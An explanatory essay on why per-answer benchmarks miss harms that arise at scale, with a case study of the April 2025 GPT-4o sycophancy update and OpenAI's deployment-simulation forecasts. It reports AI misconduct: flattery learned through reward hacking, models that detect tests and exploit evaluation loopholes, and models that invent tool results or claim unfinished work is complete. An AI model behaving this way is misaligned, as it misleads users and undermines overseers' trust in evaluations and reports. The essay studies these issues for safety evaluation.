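# Testing AI models before release for risks that arise only when many people use them

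## Why tests of one model at a time miss collective risks

A collective risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a harm that depends on how many people or agents use the model, and that no single answer reveals. (An agent is a program, built on a model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.) For example, a traffic jam can form because a thousand drivers received the same sensible directions. Developers test their models at length before release, but most of these tests assess one answer at a time, so they miss such harms.

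The models concerned are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes in a text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of text, where it learns patterns that let it predict what comes next. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to give helpful replies. The model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Others use a model through products that other companies have built on it. A model's reach is the number of people and organisations that use it, directly or through other products.

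A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score a model's answers one by one. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a well-known benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. Safety benchmarks work the same way, for instance by measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

A pre-release evaluation is any test whose result can still change the decision to release a model. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind evaluated its Gemini models. Engineers used development evaluations to guide their work during training. Assurance evaluations, which used questions the engineers had not seen, came before the decision to release. Both relied mainly on automatically graded benchmarks, alongside human testers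 who tried to provoke bad behaviour.

A benchmark score is an average over separate answers, so it doesn't depend on how many people use the model or what other users were told. But harm can grow with use in at least four ways: rare failures add up, errors coincide, people who follow the same advice interfere with one another, and users or agents change one another's behaviour. Any of these can lead to a systemic risk, meaning a risk to a whole system such as a market, an election or public health (EU law uses the term more narrowly). Many collective harms are far smaller.

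### Adding up

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone uses it. Over n uses, the expected number of dangerous answers is pn. If p is one in a million, a test with 10,000 questions has only about a 1% chance of finding even one dangerous answer. But if a billion people each ask the model one question a week, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers a week.

A model that passes a test without a single failure could still fail many times once it is widely used. After 10,000 answers without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses. Small effects on many people also add up. If a model's advice made people one percentage point more likely to skip a medical check-up, a study with a few hundred participants would miss the effect, but among ten million people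 who received the advice, there would be 100,000 more missed check-ups.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures to expect after release by multiplying the probability of failure per use, p, by the number of uses, n. It finds that models with similar benchmark results can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. The paper presents the formula as a first approximation that assumes independent uses. The average holds without that assumption, but dependence changes the spread. Failures with a common cause occur together, so most weeks have few failures and a few weeks have very many.

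Estimating p is the harder problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had a model reword harmful requests 25 times each and compared how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. Rewording alone could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. So p is an average over everything users will type, weighted by how often they type it, and a tester who guesses the mix wrong can be off by a factor of a hundred. A developer with good estimates of the mix and the model's reach can calculate this kind of harm before release.

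### Correlation

When many people make independent mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, such as next year's demand for a product, and each estimate misses by a random error with standard deviation s (roughly, the typical size of the miss). If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If the errors of n people each have standard deviation s, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n². This equals s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but the variance never falls below rs². If s = 10 and n = 100, the standard deviation of the average is 1 when r = 0 and about 5.5 when r = 0.3. Adding a million people would barely reduce the second figure. With r = 0.3, the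 average error of a hundred people varies about as much as that of three people whose errors are independent.

Political theory has long relied on individual errors cancelling out. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that the majority in a large group of voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Real voters were never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a draft paper on the political effects of AI, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI assistants reduce this independence more than newspapers do, because people consult them throughout the day on work and personal matters, and in private, where no competitor can point out a shared mistake.

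A model's benchmark score doesn't show whether it makes the same mistakes as other models, but its individual answers do. Two models can both score 80% while one fails on the questions that other models also fail on and the other fails on different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to a rival's model is therefore weak protection against monoculture, the situation in which most people who make one kind of decision use the same model or very similar ones.

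*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that copies of a single model had an error correlation of 0.679 on forecasting questions, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the result shows no benefit from using ten copies instead of one.

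Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas earlier research gives 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the 0.77 follows from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that a claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, because two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts without depending on each other. The cause of the correlation makes no difference to the average, but it matters for judging a release, because the useful comparison is with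 the people who would otherwise have made up their own minds, and they find hard questions hard too.

For correlated models to do damage, people must also adopt their errors. Spiro tested for this using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' answers once Spiro allowed for the drift of all forecasts towards the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters, who were far more accurate than any of the three models, had little reason to copy them.

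### Crowding

Some advice loses its value as more people follow it. If v(x) is what each follower gains when x people follow the advice, a benchmark in effect measures v(1), but when n users follow it, each gains v(n). Interference is the general term for the effect of one person's use of a model on other people's results.

In a simple example, a thousand drivers must each choose between two roads. The main road takes 10 + x/50 minutes and the side road takes 15 + x/50 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on that road. A lone driver needs about 10 minutes on the main road and about 15 on the side road, so "Take the main road" is the right answer. A model that always gives this answer scores 100% on a benchmark of such questions.

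If all thousand drivers ask the model and follow its advice to take the main road, the trip takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes. The side road is empty, and a driver who ignored the advice would arrive in about 15. Nobody gains by switching when both roads take the same time, so 10 + x/50 = 15 + (1,000 − x)/50, where x is the number of drivers on the main road. This gives x = 625. With 625 drivers on the main road and 375 on the side road, every trip takes 22.5 minutes. Compared with this split, the advice adds 7.5 minutes to each trip, or 125 hours in all, although a grader would not mark any driver's answer wrong.

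| Drivers on the main road | Minutes on the main road | Minutes on the side road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 800 | 26 | 19 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 | no drivers | 30 |

(A split of 562 and 438 would bring the average down slightly further, to 22.3 minutes, but the drivers on the side road would then have the longer journey and a reason to switch.)

Whether the advice does harm depends on how many drivers follow it. If only 300 do and the other 700 look for the faster road themselves, 325 of those 700 join the main road, both roads settle at 22.5 minutes, and the advice does no harm. It causes a loss only when more than 625 drivers follow it, so a pilot with a few hundred users would not have revealed the problem.

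The remedy would also lower the model's score. A better model would send each driver to the main road with a probability of 62.5% and to the side road otherwise, which keeps travel times close to 22.5 minutes. It would score about 62.5%, because the benchmark accepts only "main road" as an answer. A developer could discover all this before release, but would need to know how travel time rises with traffic and how many drivers will follow the model's advice, and the benchmark supplies neither. Engineers can measure how traffic affects travel time, but the equivalent relationship in a labour market or a stock exchange is much harder to measure.

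Officials can be overwhelmed in a similar way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss public comments on proposed regulations, which agencies must often process. With AI, writing another polished comment takes almost no effort, and each person or group gains visibility by sending more. When everybody does so, the staff cannot read them all. In game theory, this is a congestion game, in which a shared resource gets worse as more people use it. They also cite a precedent that did not involve AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections.

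### Interaction

The drivers in the example share a road but do not influence one another's choices, whereas users and agents often do. For example, a person may repeat what a chatbot told them, or one agent's output may become another's input. Suppose each affected user passes the effect on to R others on average. One initial case then leads to a total of 1 + R + R² + … cases, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. The total is 2 when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and only the size of the population limits the spread. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for outbreaks. A test of single answers can detect the initial case, but it cannot measure R, which depends on who is in contact with whom and what they pass on.

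*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls current safety methods "pointwise", because they govern how one copy of a model responds to one input. Models that each behave well can together produce results that nobody trained them to produce, and those results can also depend on the number of agents. The paper offers this as a conceptual argument and a classification of risks.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe the same problem inside a single product. In their invented example, an employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A service from another supplier classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to the supposed crisis. The employee's passing remark ends up as a formal report.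 Someone testing the language model alone would judge its reply suitable, given the information it received. Each firm typically sees only its own part of the chain, so it can be unclear who should run the test that would catch the fault.

### How few tests reach beyond single answers

The best-known attempt to get testers to consider such harms is a framework by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. It divides evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the context in which a model is used, and the paper illustrates them with misinformation. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model states falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, they measure whether readers believe them, which depends on who the readers are and how the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they assess whether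 widespread falsehoods damage public knowledge or trust in the media, which depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. The paper calls capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". It places monoculture in the systemic layer, along with effects too small to notice in individual conversations.

The group also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI known to its members and reviewers up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The survey counted each evaluation once, whatever its size or quality, and left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, including many from economics and public health. A different way of counting would change the percentages but would be very unlikely to change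 their order.

The layers describe where testers look and do not match the four mechanisms one to one. Testers can estimate added-up failures and correlated errors from the answers that capability tests already produce, provided they keep the individual answers and know how people use the model. To test for crowding and interaction, they need the upper two layers. Weidinger and Isaac consider developers best placed to test capability, application developers and public authorities to test human interaction, and broader public stakeholders to forecast and assess effects on society. This division of expertise is reasonable, but it leaves the systemic tests to people who often cannot use a model until its developer has released it.

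By 2026, ordinary testing had become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The United Nations report still describes evaluation methods as "underdeveloped" and adds that interactions between agents may create new risks. Progress on the adding-up problem includes *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), part of a line of work that estimates how a model will behave across realistic use before anyone outside the company has access to it.

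Public reporting has progressed less. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They graded the detail on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, and developers' reporting on bias and environmental cost had declined over time. Part of the gap arises because the study selected outside sources that contained an evaluation but counted developers' reports even if they had none. The study also excluded all effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, so it gives no figure for the systemic layer.

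### The calls for wider tests, and the case for benchmarks

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, criticise current tests on three grounds. Most tests examine a single exchange, although people talk to models for months. They assume one typical user, although a model may treat people differently according to their dialect or apparent identity. They also record what a model says but not how it affects the reader. In the paper's hypothetical example, a student talks to an AI companion every day. Each reply passes a safety test, yet over several months the student comes to depend on the companion for decisions and comfort. The paper proposes tests that use realistic conversations and measure changes in users' beliefs, feelings and behaviour. Testers would choose between live participants, records of real chats and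 simulated users according to cost and purpose. The harm in the example can happen to one person alone, so it is not in itself a collective risk, but tests for crowding or the spread of an effect must also include people or good stand-ins for them.

Neumann and Singh want audits that follow a request through the whole chain of components, in addition to tests of the model. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, revised draft, March 2026) proposes simulating entire institutions with many AI agents as participants. Researchers would use these simulations to find, for example, at what volume of submissions a public comment system stops conveying what citizens want, or how the variety of opinions in a simulated public changes when most of its members use the same model. The draft acknowledges that the simulations inherit the biases of the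 models that play the citizens, and that researchers must calibrate the simulations against real data.

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that benchmarks still have practical advantages. Testers can run one in hours, repeat it after every change to the model and put the same questions to a competing model. A study with human participants takes far longer, needs ethical approval if it may expose people to harm, and can't be repeated with exactly the same group. Weidinger and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used automatic grading to cope with the "scale and pace of evaluation demand". Ibrahim and colleagues themselves call controlled test sets a necessary starting point, and if a model fails a simple safety test, testers don't need an expensive study to show that it isn't ready.

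Testing before release also faces the Collingridge dilemma: people understand a technology's effects best after they have adopted it widely, when it has become hard to change. Waiting for good evidence on systemic effects means waiting until after release. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 framework that the direct effects may remain unknown until then, and suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies in the meantime.

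Other critics doubt that society-wide tests are needed. Some expect institutions to adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the time available may have shrunk from decades to years, and that AI may weaken those institutions. Others expect better-behaved models to solve the problem. That would help where the harm comes from flattery or deception, but even a perfectly behaved model makes it easy to flood an agency with comments. The first dispute depends on how fast institutions can adapt, and the draft offers historical analogies for this but no measurements. In the second, the draft's argument is better than the critics', because the road example involves no misbehaviour to correct.

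Experiments with people and automated tests can also inform each other. Once an experiment has shown that a pattern in a model's replies changes what users do, testers can search for that pattern automatically in every later model, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. This works for harms that can be detected in the text of the replies, but not for crowding. The advice "take the main road" is harmless when 300 people follow it and harmful when 1,000 do, so a test for crowding needs an estimate of how many people the model reaches as well as its answers.

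## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

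Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How ratings came to reward flattery

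In the last stage of training, a model writes answers to many prompts, and OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

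An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 6 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 8 − 2w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.4. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, although neither signal has changed.

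OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the result reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the feedback instead of doing what its developers wanted.

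### What each check measured

Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to test the model's mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, already discouraged it.

OpenAI could block a release over the results of its safety evaluations, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to do, along with high-stakes questions such as those about suicide or health. A model that praises an ordinary person's bad plan could pass all of these evaluations. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

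After long conversations with the model, some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, were told that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

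The last check was an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version while the others keep the old one. OpenAI compared the groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users who got the update liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back every day.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of some experts, and it decided to go with the results, which it later described as "the wrong call". Simon Willison, an independent software developer, considers this the biggest mistake in the affair. The decision was less strange at the time than it looks now, since a company that let a vague feeling override every measurement would release very little. But the tests did not measure what the experts were uneasy about.

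### A missing test and a misread one

OpenAI had not measured sycophancy as a condition of release, and this was easy to fix. Sycophancy is visible in single answers, so a tester can present the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the model's assessments. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI could have measured the flaw before release. ChatGPT's reach determined only how many people it affected.

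OpenAI also took users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them, which is a harder mistake to correct. Ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely, but not whether the update was good for users. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted to relying too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it could still miss harm, because a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.

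An A/B test also measures only how a new version differs from the one already in use, so it would show no change in flattery if both versions flattered people equally. The late-March version that OpenAI went back to was one of the "last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had been too sycophantic.

### How many users show signs of distress

When OpenAI released the update, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not count the vulnerable people who received the flattering answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for a later period. The table converts them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025 and the 1.2 billion reported in November 2026 by ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes an interview with the head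 of ChatGPT's consumer product.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | People, of 800 million | People, of 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

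The last column is only an extrapolation. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new number of users but no new shares, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still uses the 2025 estimate for suicidal planning. One person can show several kinds of signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

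Rare signs are also hard to count. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detection system finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and more than 40% of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful fraction of the real cases, and that small changes in method can change its figures considerably.

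The shares also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health made up 5.7% of conversations for people with more symptoms of depression and 3.1% for people with fewer. This pattern would appear if people brought existing troubles to the chatbot or if the chatbot made those troubles worse. OpenAI's estimates date from after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, so they cannot measure the effect of the April update.

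Individual cases give more reason to suspect that a model's answers can contribute to mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had such crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people's chats, mostly with GPT-4o. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical centre where 61% of the "AI psychosis" patients were in their first episode of psychosis. These studies start from people who were already in trouble, so they can show how a crisis unfolded but not how often chatbots cause one.

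A randomised test could answer that question. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a normal week, the test needs about 34,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (at the usual 5% significance level). It needs about 2.4 million on each version to detect a 10% increase, which would mean 56,000 more people a week among 800 million users. OpenAI has enough users for either test, but a small trial that counts only ratings would miss even the doubling.

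### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI soon kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on fixed sets of messages, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B tests thus measured the model's behavior as well as whether people liked it. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If similar graders produced both scores, the model may have learned to score well with those graders in ways that help users less than the figures suggest.

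In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, and it introduced the new test sets in an addendum to the system card. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* describes results on these subjects for a later model. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the updated GPT-5's answers met OpenAI's standards according to an automatic grader, up from 50% for the previous version. But clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score close to 100% partly reflects one view of what makes a good answer. By February 2026 OpenAI was also developing tests that simulate long conversations, where its safeguards had been weaker.

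OpenAI had also promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. Outsiders can hardly check whether it does so from system cards, which cover released models and not rejected candidates. It also promised an optional early trial for interested users "in some cases", but did not mention this again in its October or February posts. Commercial pressure remained: Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

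### What an ordinary A/B test cannot see

Better outcome measures would have been enough to catch the April update, because flattery mainly affects the person who receives it. Such measures do not help when one person's use of a model changes other people's results, because an ordinary A/B test assumes that this does not happen (the stable unit treatment value assumption).

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 flats, so each has a 10% chance of getting one. A new version of a chatbot writes letters that double an applicant's chance. In an A/B test, ten applicants get the new version. Their chance rises to 20%, while the other 990 compete for the remaining 98 flats at 9.9% each. The test measures a gain of about 10 percentage points. After a full release, everyone has a better letter, but there are still 100 flats, so each applicant's chance is 10% again.

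Let Y(1, s) be the average result for people who have the new version when a share s of the population has it, and Y(0, s) the average result for those who do not. An A/B test measures Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), usually for a small s. The decision to release depends on Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the difference between everyone having the new version and nobody having it. The measured difference can be larger or smaller than this one. In the earlier example of the two roads, a test on ten drivers would not reveal the traffic jam.

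### Varying the share of users: a French trial

The remedy is to vary s on purpose, rather than only choosing individuals at random. The developer divides the population into groups by region or organisation and randomly assigns each group a share of users who will get the new version (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). The developer then randomly selects those users within each group. This lets the developer compare people without the new version both with people in the same group who have it and with people in groups where nobody does.

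*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; final version 2013) used this design to study job counselling in France. Private agencies offered intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas, then randomly assigned each of the five shares to one area in each group. Their main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start.

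After eight months, people whom the agencies had invited were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than uninvited people in the same areas. But the uninvited people were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas without the programme. The invited people were therefore only about 0.4 points better off than if the programme had not existed, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. In an ordinary trial, the full 2.5 points would have been counted as the programme's benefit, although much of it came from jobs that other graduates would otherwise have got. After a year, the invited people no longer had an advantage even over uninvited people in the same areas.

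The researchers also made a rough calculation for every 1,000 people who took up the counselling. Ignoring its effect on others, they estimated that 57 found long-term jobs because of it. Allowing for that effect, they estimated that 36 did, while 48 people without counselling missed out on jobs. They warn that this does not prove a net loss, because the margin of error includes zero. The evidence of displacement is moderate for the whole sample (significant only at the 10% level), but it was stronger in regions with high unemployment during the recession, as their economic model predicted.

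The trial was less successful at showing how displacement grows with the share of people invited. The eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers in the average occupation, so inviting 75% of them instead of 25% raised the invited share of all young jobseekers by 9.5 percentage points. A trial of a chatbot would have the same difficulty in any market where most people use something else.

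### What this design would cost an AI developer

A developer could build such a trial into a staged release, in which a model reaches more people in steps. The April update went from its first users to all users in two days, which left no regions without it for comparison. A staged release would have to be much slower to be useful. The French researchers waited eight months for their main result, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, three more versions might appear before the first had been assessed. In the meantime, some regions would go without an improvement that competitors could offer them.

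The trial also needs many regions, and extra users within each region are a poor substitute. People in one region share employers, news and economic conditions, so their results are correlated. If the correlation between two people in the same region is 0.01, the 47 regions at each level provide no more information than 4,700 independent people, even if millions live in each region. That may be enough to detect a large change in waiting times or prices, but not a small change in something rare.

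Regions must also be fairly separate, as they were in France, where only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. Chatbot users exchange messages, goods and opinions across any boundary a developer might draw. This contact spreads the effects into the comparison regions, which makes the effects look smaller than they are. Companies or schools may be better units for effects that stay inside them, such as how colleagues divide their work, but not for effects on an election or a national market.

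Many of the relevant results never appear in chat logs. The French researchers had to survey thousands of people because official records did not reliably show who had found work. An AI developer would need similar data on people who do not use its product and have not agreed to take part, which raises privacy and consent questions that an ordinary product test can more easily avoid.

Finally, the design exposes whole communities to a model whose effects nobody yet knows. With equal numbers of people at the five levels, half of the participants get the new version. If ChatGPT's developer included all its users, 600 million people would get it, and the trial would hardly count as a test before release. A trial confined to a few small countries or a few hundred organisations could still change the decision about whether to release the model to everyone else. Replaying past conversations with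 an unreleased model exposes nobody, but it cannot show what people would have done with the answers.

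## Estimating behaviour across all users by replaying past conversations

In a deployment simulation, a developer takes conversations that people have had with a chatbot, removes the old model's last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. The share of new answers that are faulty is an estimate of p, the probability of a fault per use, based on what people really type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a July 2026 paper by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how accurate such estimates are.

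### How the replay works

The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off right after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each fault, they write instructions for a grader, another language model that labels the answers, and then freeze those instructions. The forecast is the share of answers that the grader flags. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and publish how far off the forecast was. Freezing the instructions prevents them from adjusting the grader after release until the forecast and the real rate agree.

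Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. Graders tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

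The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, chats with attached files, and all use of the models through other companies' products. The forecasts therefore cover only part of the models' use.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they filed forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. These came too late to affect the release, but no one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

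### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three changes of model, the real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 13 times. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these changes (92%) and the older test for 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it could not indicate a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the older test 16 times.

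Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts are, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures for each category is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

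The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its advantage over rates estimated from Challenging Prompts was borderline (p = 0.047). That comparison includes corrections made after the researchers saw the results, although correcting the Challenging Prompts estimates made them harder to beat. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made before the release, gave p = 0.13.

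| Fault, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

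The rate of false statements about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly (first row). Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something (last row). The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted level.

The prediction error for emotional reliance was smaller, but OpenAI had begun testing for this harm after the GPT-4o incident. OpenAI would have expected slightly fewer answers that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but got two and a half times as many.

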